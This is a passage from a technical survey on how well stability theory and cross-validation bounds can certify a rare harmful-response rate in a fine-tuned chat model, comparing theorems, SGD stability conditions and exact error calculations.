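The same inequality holds with the training error in place of $\hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}$ and $2\beta$ in place of the standalone $\beta$ term. The training error is usually too low, but here it does almost as well as the leave-one-out estimate because uniform stability keeps the two close. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that their method does not suit procedures that simply minimise the training error.

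### The bound for 10,000 examples

For $n = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122. If $\beta = 0$, the risk may exceed the leave-one-out estimate by up to 0.012. If $\beta = 1/n$, the square root is multiplied by 5 and the margin is 0.061. The developer's models respond harmfully to 0.01% of exchanges. Even if cross-validation found no harmful responses, the developer could conclude only that the rate is below 6.1%, or below 1.2% with a perfectly stable procedure.

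With $\beta = 0$, leave-one-out amounts to 10,000 independent tests of one model. If all of them pass, the exact upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, while the stability bound gives 122 in 10,000.

The imprecision comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which uses the range of each loss and not its variance. With $\beta = 0$ its exponent is $-2n\varepsilon^2$, which is what a normal distribution would give if each loss had a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1. The variance is that large when harmful and harmless responses are equally likely. When 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, it is about 2,500 times smaller, but the inequality does not take this into account. The developer would therefore need 150 million examples with $\beta = 0$, or 3.7 billion with $\beta = 1/n$, to reduce the margin to 0.0001, compared with 30,000 clean tests under the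 rule of three.

For rare harms, then, the theorem is vacuous even when stability is perfect. Making fine-tuning more stable would reduce the margin from 0.061 towards 0.012, but not below 0.012.

### Losses of 0 or 1

Using the theorem for harmful-output rates faces a more basic obstacle. If every loss is 0 or 1, two losses differ by either 0 or 1, so $\beta$ can only be 0 or 1. If $\beta = 0$, removing a training example never changes the verdict on any test case. Exchanging examples one at a time can turn any training set into any other, so the verdicts would be the same for all training sets. Any procedure whose verdicts depend on its training data therefore has $\beta = 1$. This is why Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári call uniform stability "unpleasantly restrictive".

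Bousquet and Elisseeff's remedy is a smoother surrogate loss. Many classifiers compute a real number and predict a label from its sign. The margin is the size of that number, counted as positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong. The surrogate loss is 1 for a wrong label, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen width $\gamma$, and is 0 beyond that. If removing an example changes the classifier's number by at most $\beta$, the surrogate loss changes by at most $\beta/\gamma$, and the theorem applies with $\beta/\gamma$ in place of $\beta$. The surrogate loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so the result is also an upper bound on the true error rate.

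This makes the theorem usable for classification, but it raises the estimate because correct answers with small margins count as partial errors. Reducing $\gamma$ weakens that effect but increases the stability term. With $\beta = 1/n$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the margin of error for 10,000 examples is 0.50. The margin of error also has a minimum of 0.012, because the surrogate still ranges from 0 to 1.

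Some learners have a small $\beta$ under losses of this kind. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this for procedures that minimise the training loss plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the size of the fitted function. These include the support vector machine, a classifier widely used at the time. In a common normalisation, its real-valued output has $\beta \le 1/(2\lambda n)$. A penalty weight of 1/2 gives $\beta = 1/n$, and with $\gamma = 1$ the margin of error is the 0.061 computed above. With a weight of 0.01 the margin is 2.5, more than the whole range of the loss. In general, the penalty weight must stay well above $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the margin small. The proofs also require a loss that is convex in the prediction and a convex set of functions. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty on large weights, but a language model does not meet the other conditions.

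Because a chat model chooses its words at random, the developer has another way to avoid the problem, which is to define the loss on a prompt as the probability of a harmful response. This probability changes gradually as the weights change. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) describes a class of randomised predictors for which defining the loss this way guarantees stability. Their predictions are differentially private, meaning that replacing one training example changes the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. For any loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss then changes by at most $e^{\epsilon} - 1$. This bound is about 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and exceeds 1 for $\epsilon = 1$, and a stability coefficient of $1/n$ requires $\epsilon$ to be about $1/n$. Ordinary fine-tuning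 has no such privacy guarantee.

It is also possible to keep the 0-1 loss and give up the worst case. Under hypothesis stability, $\beta$ limits only the average change in loss, over random training sets and test cases. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a case the label of the most similar training example, has an average coefficient of at most $1.6/n$ under the 0-1 loss. For this weaker condition Bousquet and Elisseeff prove, again with probability $1 - \delta$,

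$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; \hat R_{\mathrm{loo}} + \sqrt{\frac{1 + 6n\beta}{2n\delta}}.$$

The table compares the margins that the two theorems add to the leave-one-out estimate for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. One column uses a worst-case coefficient and the other uses an average, which never exceeds the worst case.

| Stability coefficient | Margin from uniform stability | Margin from average stability |
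|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| $1/n$ | 0.061 | 0.084 |
| $10/n$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $100/n$ | 4.9 | 0.78 |

The 1 under the root also comes from the range. For losses of 0 or 1, a tighter calculation replaces it with $2p$, which reduces the margin for a perfectly stable procedure from 0.032 to 0.00045, the same as from Efron–Stein and Chebyshev. However, the dependence on $\delta$ is worse than before, since raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% widens the margin sevenfold. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári obtain exponential tails from average-case coefficients using an exponential version of the Efron–Stein inequality for $k$ folds.

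### Sharper bounds

The 2002 theorem becomes much weaker when $\beta$ is larger than $1/n$, because it multiplies $\beta$ by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. Later work removed nearly all of that factor. These results concern the training error and measure stability by replacing an example, which at most doubles the coefficient.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, explain where the factor comes from. The gap between risk and training error is a sum of $n$ terms, one per example, and each term depends a little on all the other examples. The 2002 argument would give the same answer if these dependent parts all rose and fell together. In fact they are only weakly correlated and largely cancel. To exploit this, the proof groups the examples into pairs, then groups of four, and so on up to the whole dataset, and bounds the fluctuation at each level.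 There are about $\log_2 n$ levels, hence a factor of $\log n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\big|R(\hat f) - \hat R_{\mathrm{train}}\big| \;\lesssim\; \beta \,\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. Feldman and Vondrák had earlier proved a similar result with an extra logarithmic factor, after a first improvement in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). The next table gives the stability term alone for $n = 10{,}000$, without constants or confidence factors.

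| Bound | Stability term | $\beta = 1/n$ | $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\beta\sqrt{n}$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $\sqrt{\beta}$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\beta(\ln n)^2$ | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | $\beta\ln n$ | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

The improvement holds for large $n$, but it does not help a developer with 10,000 examples. At that size and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof by Bousquet and colleagues give a margin of 0.22 for $\beta = 0$ and 0.73 for $\beta = 1/n$, while the older theorem gives 0.012 and 0.061.

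All four bounds also contain a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.01, which is a hundred times the harm rate. No proof can remove this term for all data. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the error can be as large as $\beta + 1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant, which matches the best upper bound apart from logarithmic factors. Feldman and Vondrák point out that the sampling term is necessary even for a procedure that ignores its data. But the worst case for such a procedure is a loss that is 0 or 1 with similar probability, which is very unlike a rare harm.

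Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, prove a bound that does take advantage of low error. For any $\eta > 0$,

$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; (1+\eta)\,\hat R_{\mathrm{train}} + c\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big)\Big(\beta\ln n + \frac1n\Big)\ln(1/\delta),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. With no training errors and perfect stability, the right-hand side is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. The rule of three has the same form. This is the closest that the stability literature comes to a useful statement about rare harms, but the stability term is still a problem. With $\beta = 1/n$ and no training errors, the bound is at least 31 in 10,000 times $c$. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also warn that fitting the training data more closely can make a procedure less stable, so a developer may not be able to have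 both a training error of zero and a small $\beta$.

### Does fine-tuning meet the conditions?

Stochastic gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. At each step $t$, it picks a training example at random and moves the weights a short distance, proportional to a step size $\alpha_t$, in the direction that most reduces the loss on that example. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved that, under certain conditions, this method is uniformly stable when the loss is averaged over the random seed.

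Their argument compares two runs with the same seed on datasets that differ in one example. At most steps both runs pick an example that the datasets share. If the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance the weights move, and if $\alpha_t \le 2/H$, such a step never drives the two sets of weights further apart. With probability $1/n$ the runs pick the example that differs. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, this step adds at most $2\alpha_t L$ to the gap. After $T$ steps, then,

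$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

Shorter training and smaller steps thus improve stability. But if the developer makes three passes through the data with a constant step size $\alpha$, then $T = 3n$ and the bound is $6L^2\alpha$, which does not fall as the dataset grows. Adding a strong enough penalty on large weights to a convex loss keeps the coefficient at order $1/n$ however long training lasts. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) finds that for nonsmooth losses, the standard step size for a single pass, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, gives a vacuous stability bound.

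Language models have non-convex losses, so even a step on a shared example can drive the two training runs apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore use the fact that the runs are identical until they first reach the example that differs, which usually takes a good part of the first pass. If the steps are small by then, the gap between the runs is unlikely to grow much. The theorem, which *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) restates, requires step sizes that never increase and are at most $c/t$ at step $t$, for some constant $c$.

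For step sizes $\alpha_t = a/(Ht)$, the original analysis gives a $\beta$ of order $T^{a/(1+a)}/n$. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) improve this to $T^{a}/n^{1+a}$ and prove that no better rate is possible in general. For three passes through 10,000 examples with $a = 1/2$, these rates are 0.0031 and 0.00017, leaving out constants. For a constant step size, they construct losses for which the gap between the two runs grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no general theorem can give a useful $\beta$ without further assumptions about the loss or the data.

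Ordinary fine-tuning does not satisfy the step-size condition in any useful sense. According to *On Uniform Boundedness Properties of SGD and its Momentum Variants* (2022), step sizes that shrink as fast as $1/t$ often perform poorly in practice, and schedules such as cosine decay are more popular. Any finite run satisfies $\alpha_t \le c/t$ if $c$ is large enough, but $c$ has to be $\alpha T$ for a constant step size and about a quarter of that for cosine decay. As $c$ grows, the exponent in Hardt and colleagues' rate approaches 1 and the bound approaches $T/n$, which gives no useful limit after the first pass through the data. A warm-up phase, in which the step size rises, also violates the requirement that step sizes never increase. Fine-tuning also commonly uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, rather than plain SGD. Some work extends the theory beyond plain SGD.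 For instance, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum.

Fine-tuning can still be stable when these conditions fail. The exponential growth occurs for losses and data that Zhang and colleagues designed to produce it. They note that even for convex losses, the predicted decline in performance over long training is not commonly observed. But without a theorem that guarantees a small $\beta$, the developer would have to measure stability.

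If a small $\beta$ were available, the stability guarantee would extend to safety prompts from $Q$, which cross-validation does not cover. This is because Hardt and colleagues bound the distance between two sets of weights, and the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt varies smoothly with the weights. McDiarmid's inequality would then limit how far one model's risk on safety prompts can exceed the average over training sets. With a replacement coefficient of $1/n$ and 10,000 training examples, the limit is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 0.01 percentage points would require a coefficient about 120 times smaller.

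Even that guarantee would cover only the choice of training data. Hardt and colleagues give both runs the same seed and then average over seeds, so their coefficient can be tiny even when different seeds lead to very different models. The gaps that Cao and colleagues found between seeds could occur even if the coefficient were zero.

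## Upper bounds that depend on the number of folds

Leave-one-out is impractical for fine-tuning, so developers normally use five or ten folds. With more folds, each model trains on more of the data, but it is tested on fewer cases and shares more of its training data with the other models.

### At least as good as one held-out fold

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) removes the mismatch between the fold models and the final model by using a random mixture of the fold models as the final model. For each new case, the mixture picks one of the $k$ fold models at random and returns that model's answer. Its risk is therefore the average of the $k$ models' risks. Each fold gives an unbiased estimate of its own model's risk, so the k-fold estimate is an unbiased estimate of the mixture's risk, whether or not the training procedure is stable. Nachum and colleagues call this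 setting non-standard. The developer could adopt it by hosting five fine-tuned models and sending each customer to one at random, but each model would have been trained on only 8,000 examples.

Let $D_j$ be the error of fold $j$, meaning the observed harmful-output rate of model $j$ on that fold minus its true rate. By Jensen's inequality, for any power $q \ge 1$,

$$\Big|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k D_j\Big|^q \;\le\; \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k |D_j|^q .$$

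All the $D_j$ have the same distribution, so the right-hand side has the same expected value as $|D_1|^q$, the error from testing on a single held-out fold. With $q = 2$, the mean squared error of the k-fold estimate is therefore no larger than that of an estimate from a held-out set of $n/k$ cases. Blum and colleagues prove that the k-fold error is strictly smaller when $2 < k < n$, under mild conditions that include the procedure ignoring the order of its examples.

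Leave-one-out can estimate risk no better than a single test case does. Blum and colleagues give an example from Kearns and Ron, in which a procedure predicts "positive" for every case if its training data contain an even number of positive examples, and "negative" otherwise. Every leave-one-out prediction is then right if the whole dataset has an odd number of positives, and wrong if it has an even number. When half of all cases are positive, every model the procedure produces has a risk of 50%, but the leave-one-out estimate is always 0% or 100%.

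The same convexity argument shows that Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration bound for averages of independent losses, holds for the k-fold estimate as if the test had used $n/k$ cases. With five folds and no harmful responses, the upper bound on the mixture's rate is still 2.7% at 95% confidence, because Hoeffding's inequality, like McDiarmid's, uses the range of the loss.

Exact binomial probabilities give a much better limit. If model $j$ has rate $p_j$, its fold of $m$ cases is clean with probability $(1-p_j)^m$. Let $W_j$ be $(1-p_j)^{-m}$ if the fold is clean and 0 otherwise, so that $W_j$ has mean 1. The geometric mean of the $W_j$ never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so its expected value is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. When every fold is clean, the geometric mean is at least $(1-\bar p)^{-m}$, where $\bar p$ is the mixture's rate.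 At 95% confidence, then,

$$\bar p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{m}.$$

This is the rule of three for a single fold. Five clean folds of 2,000 support exchanges each limit the mixture's rate on such exchanges to 15 in 10,000, without assuming stability. The 10,000 tests count as only 2,000 because the bound holds even if all five folds err together. Kale, Kumar and their co-authors later used stability to quantify how much the extra folds reduce the variance.

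### Stability to losing a whole fold

Most developers retrain on all their data and release that model, so they need to know how much difference a missing fold makes. In their 2017 paper, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári measure this with $L_q$ stability. Let $\hat f$ be the model trained on all $n$ examples and $\hat f^{(-j)}$ the model that omits fold $j$. The coefficient is

$$\beta_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(\hat f, Z) - \ell(\hat f^{(-j)}, Z)\big|^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

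where $Z$ is fresh test data, the same for both models. The expectation runs over training sets and test data from the actual distribution. With $q = 1$ this is hypothesis stability, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst case, as in uniform stability.

When the loss on a single test case is 0 or 1, the absolute change in loss from omitting the fold is also 0 or 1, and raising it to the power $q$ leaves it unchanged. Therefore $\beta_q = \pi^{1/q}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that omitting the fold changes the verdict. If it changes 1 verdict in 10,000, then $\beta_1 = 0.0001$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_8 = 0.32$. The coefficients for large $q$ matter because the high moments of a random quantity determine how often it takes extreme values.

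The proof splits the error into three terms:

$$\big|\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}} - R(\hat f)\big| \le \big|\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}} - \mathbb{E}\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}\big| + \big|R(\hat f) - \mathbb{E}R(\hat f)\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}} - \mathbb{E}R(\hat f)\big|.$$

The left-hand term is the random error of the estimate. The middle term is the distance between the released model's risk and the procedure's average risk. The right-hand term is the bias from training on smaller sets, which is at most $\beta_1$.

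To bound the two random terms, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári strengthen the Efron–Stein inequality, which controls only the variance. Let $F$ be either random quantity, let $F_{-j}$ be a version computed without fold $j$, and let $V = \sum_j (F - F_{-j})^2$. The ordinary inequality uses only the mean of $V$. The exponential version also requires that $V$ rarely goes far above its mean: for every $t > 0$, the excess may be larger than $\sqrt{2vt} + ct$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$, for some constants $v$ and $c$. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, state the result as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

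$$|F - \mathbb{E}F| \le 2\sqrt{\Big(\mathbb{E}V + \frac{a^2 v}{2}\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} + \frac23\Big(ac + \frac1a\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The parameter $a$ can be any positive number. It appears because the proof applies the inequality to $aF$ and then divides by $a$. The analyst chooses $a$ to balance the terms that grow with it against the $1/a$ term.

Each of the $k$ folds adds about $\beta_2^2$ to the mean of $V$. Leaving out constants, Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper then has the form

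$$\big|\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}} - R(\hat f)\big| \;\lesssim\; \beta_1 + \beta_2\sqrt{k\ln(1/\delta)} + \Big(a\tau + \frac1a\Big)\ln(1/\delta),$$

where $\tau$ depends on how quickly the coefficients grow with $q$ and is zero if they are all zero.

For a fixed number of folds, the bound shrinks to zero with more data only if $\beta_2$ does. In leave-one-out cross-validation, $k = n$, so $\beta_2$ must fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $\beta_2$ must be well below 0.01. For a 0-1 loss, this means that omitting one example changes far fewer than 1 in 10,000 verdicts.

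When $k$ is fixed, $\beta_2$ measures the effect of losing a whole fold, so the condition is harder to meet than it looks. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári warn that anyone who fixes $k$ at 5 or 10, as is common, assumes the procedure is stable when it loses a fifth or a tenth of its data. They add that the guarantee is weak for learners prone to overfitting.

However, a learner can overfit by memorising its training data and still be stable. Their 2019 paper describes a rule that repeats the label of a training example when a new case is almost identical to it, and otherwise gives a fixed answer. Its training error is always zero, though its true risk may be much higher. As the dataset grows, fewer new cases are close enough to a training example to receive a memorised label, so the rule becomes very stable and leave-one-out estimates its risk correctly.

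### Five folds can stay wrong as the dataset grows

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, prove that the concern about fixed $k$ is justified. They assume uniform stability with a coefficient of at most $C/t$ for training sets of size $t$, which is the usual rate for well-behaved learners. Omitting a fold means removing examples one at a time, from $n$ down to $n - n/k$, and the possible changes add up to

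$$\sum_{t=n-n/k+1}^{n} \frac{C}{t} \;\le\; C\ln\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

This limit on the bias does not depend on $n$. With five folds it is $0.22\,C$ however much data the developer has.

Aghbalou and colleagues show that the bias can be this large by constructing a linear regression in which the penalty on large coefficients weakens as data accumulate, so that more training data never increase the loss on any case. With 10,000 examples and losses of up to 10, removing one example changes no loss by more than 0.0002, but five-fold cross-validation has an average error between 0.40 and 0.45, and ten-fold between 0.19 and 0.21. They also analyse a corrected k-fold estimate that adjusts for the smaller training sets, and prove that its error does shrink to zero for uniformly stable procedures.

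The table shows how two bounds change with the number of folds, for 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. One is Blum and colleagues' Hoeffding bound for the random mixture. The other is Aghbalou and colleagues' bound for a model retrained on all the data, with $C = 1$.

| Folds | Cases per fold | Margin for the mixture | Margin for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.77 |
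| 5 | 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.082 |

Using more folds weakens the guarantee for the mixture but strengthens the one for the retrained model. No bound in either column is close to a harm rate of 0.0001.

The 2017 theorem is also hard to apply to fine-tuning because it covers only deterministic procedures, meaning those that always return the same model for the same data. The developer can make fine-tuning deterministic by fixing the seed, but omitting a fold still changes the order in which training runs through the remaining examples, much as a new seed would. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, changing only the seed shifted compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 percentage points, so verdicts on at least 5% of the requests must have changed. If omitting a fold also changed at least 5% of the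 verdicts on the test cases, $\beta_2$ would be at least 0.22, and the $\beta_2\sqrt{k}$ term for five folds would be at least 0.5.

### A model that never changes

The 2017 theorem fails for a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same model, with a harmful-output rate $p$ of 1 in 10,000. Omitting a fold doesn't change the model, so $\tau$ and every $\beta_q$ are zero. The bound then reduces to a multiple of $\ln(1/\delta)/a$, and the analyst can make $a$ as large as they like. With $a$ equal to a million, the theorem would guarantee, at 95% confidence, an error below 1 in 100,000.

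That is impossible because, even for a fixed model, the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. It equals the true rate only in the 37% of datasets with exactly one harmful response, and in the rest it is wrong by at least 1 in 10,000.

The mistake appears to be in the paper's appendix, in the proof of Lemma 2, which bounds how much the estimate changes when a fold is removed. The proof compares losses on different folds, but it bounds the difference with a coefficient that compares two models on the same fold. Even if the model never changes, its error rates on two folds of $m$ cases differ by chance. The difference has variance $2p(1-p)/m$, which the stability coefficient does not include.

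The 2019 paper repairs the argument for leave-one-out and leaves k-fold cross-validation to future work. Its proof compares the losses of two models on the same example, and accounts separately for the loss on the removed example. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}V \;\le\; \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f^{(-i)}, z_i)^2\big] + 2n\beta_2^2,$$

with $\beta_2$ now the coefficient for removing one example from $n-1$. For the model that never changes, the first part is $2p/n$, not zero. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári say explicitly that an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ remains even for a perfectly stable procedure. The losses also enter the terms that grow with $a$, so a very large $a$ no longer helps.

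The repaired theorem is still far too loose for rare harms. For the unchanging model and 10,000 examples, its margin at 95% confidence is 8.0 percentage points with the best choice of $a$, which is about 150. The two-sided form of Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives 1.4 points. If harm were 100 times rarer, the typical error of the estimate would fall tenfold, but the repaired theorem's margin would fall only to 6.5 points. The margin falls so little because the theorem has to control all the moments, and the $q$-norm of a 0-1 loss, $p^{1/q}$, hardly falls with $p$ when $q$ is large.

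The 2019 proof also has a smaller gap. The exponential inequality requires that removing an example change $F$ by at most 1. The proof applies the inequality to $aF$, so removing an example must change $F$ by at most $1/a$. Losses between 0 and 1 do not guarantee this when $a$ exceeds 1. The paper's variant for unbounded losses replaces examples instead of removing them and does not need this condition, but one of its assumptions is stronger by a factor of four. The unchanging model meets the condition because one example contributes at most $1/n$ to its estimate.

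### What remains true for k folds

The 2017 theorem's other two terms do not have this problem, because they compare models on the same test distribution. Only the random error of the estimate needs a different bound, and the ordinary Efron–Stein inequality provides one for its variance. Construct $F_{-j}$ from the k-fold estimate by making two changes. Replace the score on fold $j$ with the true risk of the model that omitted it, and score every other fold with a model that omitted both that fold and fold $j$. Nothing in $F_{-j}$ then depends on fold $j$, and the inequality gives

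$$\mathrm{SD}\big(\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} + s\sqrt{k}.$$

Here $p$ is the average harmful-output rate of the fold models, and $s$ is the root-mean-square change in the score on one fold when training also leaves out another fold. If the model never changes, $s = 0$ and the bound is exact.

This bound is somewhat smaller when harmful responses are rare. Suppose there are five folds of 2,000 support exchanges, and two models each respond harmfully to 1 exchange in 10,000, but never to the same one. Then $s$ is about 3.2 in 10,000, and the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 8 in 10,000. The single-case coefficient for the same two models is $\beta_2 = \sqrt{0.0002} = 0.014$, so $\beta_2\sqrt 5$ is 0.032, about 45 times as large as $s\sqrt 5$. The coefficient $s$ is much smaller because harmful verdicts that appear and disappear largely average out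 over a fold, whereas computing $\beta_2$ involves squaring each change before averaging.

Like the variance bound for leave-one-out, this bound does not limit the gap between the released model's risk and the estimate's average. Here, that average is the procedure's average risk when it trains on 8,000 examples.

A developer can estimate average-case coefficients from data, but no finite sample can establish a worst case over all training sets. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) uses measured hypothesis stability to bound how far k-fold cross-validation can underestimate the test error. The bound covers all the candidate models, and its correction depends on the logarithm of their number divided by $n$. If two candidates have the same cross-validation error, the more stable one has the smaller upper bound on test error.

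For rare harms, this measurement requires many prompts. To confirm that omitting a fold changes fewer than 1 verdict in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 fresh prompts on which the models trained with and without that fold got the same verdicts. The same number of clean responses from the released model would directly bound its harmful-output rate at 1 in 10,000.

### Rare regions of the data

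McDiarmid's inequality, on which Bousquet and Elisseeff relied, ignores the small variance of rare losses. Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, avoid a similar problem with a version of the inequality that takes variance into account. They study how well a classifier performs on a rare part of the data, a region $A$ that contains a fraction $\alpha$ of all cases:

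$$R_\alpha(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f, Z) \mid Z \in A].$$

In their main example, the region consists of the inputs with the largest norms.

Aghbalou and colleagues prove an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ for the risk within the region, as one would expect from the $n\alpha$ examples that fall there. The simplest alternative is to take an ordinary bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for all the data and divide it by $\alpha$, because the risk within the region is an average over only that fraction of cases. This gives $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the region contains about 100 examples. Before constants, the first bound is 0.1 and the second is 3.2, which is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1.

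The constants undo much of this improvement at practical sample sizes. With 100 examples in the region and 95% confidence, the terms of the k-fold bound with known constants add up to about 7. To reduce their sum to 0.1, the developer would need about 460,000 examples in the region, or 460 million in all. Another term has an unspecified constant and grows with $\sqrt k$, so the bound weakens as the number of folds increases. For schemes with very small test sets, including leave-one-out, Aghbalou and colleagues prove a separate bound that depends on the size of the training sets, but its margin grows in proportion to $1/\delta$.

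A rare region is also different from a rare loss. If 1 support exchange in 1,000 mentions medication, those exchanges form a region that the developer can identify before training any model. The model might respond harmfully to 30% of them, in which case a margin of 0.1 would be informative. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 over all exchanges does not define such a region, because the exchanges that lead to harm vary with the model.

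The two problems coincide only if the developer knows in advance that all harm falls within a particular region. The overall harmful-output rate is then $\alpha$ times the rate within the region, and the error in estimating it is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n\alpha} = \sqrt{\alpha/n}$. For the same $n$ and $\alpha$, this error is 1 in 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem also assumes that training is empirical risk minimisation, meaning that it finds the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples in the region. The model must come from a class with a finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity based on how many cases the class can label in every possible way. The bound grows with the square root of that dimension. Fine-tuning a language model on all 10,000 exchanges does not minimise the loss within a rare region, and it may not find a minimum at all. Aghbalou and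 colleagues leave the corresponding question for stable procedures to future research.

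## Cross-validation error computed exactly and in simulation

An exact calculation of the error can show that cross-validation is inaccurate, which a wide upper bound cannot. If the calculated error is large for some procedure and data, cross-validation is that inaccurate in that case, and no sharper proof will change it. Simulation gives similar evidence for procedures whose error is too complicated to calculate exactly. However, a result for one procedure may not hold for another.

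### The majority learner

Nachum and colleagues calculated cross-validation's error for the majority rule, which always predicts the more common training label. They assumed that each label is a fair coin flip, so any prediction is wrong half the time and every model the rule can produce has a risk of exactly 50%. One model's risk therefore equals the procedure's average risk, and cross-validation estimates both without bias. Its only error comes from chance variation in the test results.

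For 1,000 independent tests of a fixed model, the root mean squared error would be $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 0.016. Leave-one-out on 1,000 examples has a much larger error because of ties. Suppose the dataset contains exactly 500 of each label. Leaving out a 1 leaves 499 ones and 500 zeros, so the rule predicts 0 and is wrong. Leaving out a 0 makes it predict 1, which is also wrong. The rule therefore fails all 1,000 tests, and the estimate is 100%. In any other dataset, removing one example doesn't change the majority, and the estimate equals the share of the less common label, usually a little under 50%. A tie has a probability of only 2.5%, but it raises the root mean squared error to 0.081.

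Larger folds produce a milder form of the same effect. Let $A_i$ be the share of zeros in fold $i$ minus the share of ones. Let $B_i$ be $+\frac12$ if the model tested on that fold predicts 1, and $-\frac12$ if it predicts 0. The observed error on the fold is then $\frac12 + A_iB_i$, and the covariance between two folds is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}[A_1B_1A_2B_2] = \mathbb{E}[(A_1B_2)(A_2B_1)].$$

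The two models have $n-2m$ training examples in common, where $m$ is the fold size. Given these shared examples, $A_1B_2$ depends only on fold 1, which is in model 2's training set, and $A_2B_1$ depends only on fold 2. The two products are then independent and have the same distribution, so the covariance is the average of a square and cannot be negative.

That square has a simple meaning. Let $v$ be the probability, given the shared examples, that one particular example in a fold casts the deciding vote in the model it helps to train. The covariance is a quarter of the average of $v^2$. Write $b(r, j)$ for the probability of exactly $j$ ones among $r$ fair coin flips, and $h$ for $(n-m)/2$ rounded down. An example casts the deciding vote when the other $m-1$ examples in its fold and the shared examples together contain exactly $h$ ones. In this notation, the exact formula of Nachum and colleagues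 is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac14 \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} b(m-1,\, j)^2\; b(n-2m,\, h-j).$$

A deciding vote is likely only if the shared examples are within about $\sqrt m$ votes of a tie, which has a probability of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. In that case $v$ is about $1/\sqrt m$. The average of $v^2$ is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{mn}$, which equals $\sqrt k/n$. The mean squared error of cross-validation is

$$\frac{1}{4n} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Cov},$$

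so it is also of order $\sqrt k/n$, compared with $1/n$ for an independent test set. The table gives the values for 1,000 examples.

| Folds | Correlation between two folds | Root mean squared error | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.020 | 610 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.022 | 510 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 420 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.081 | 38 |

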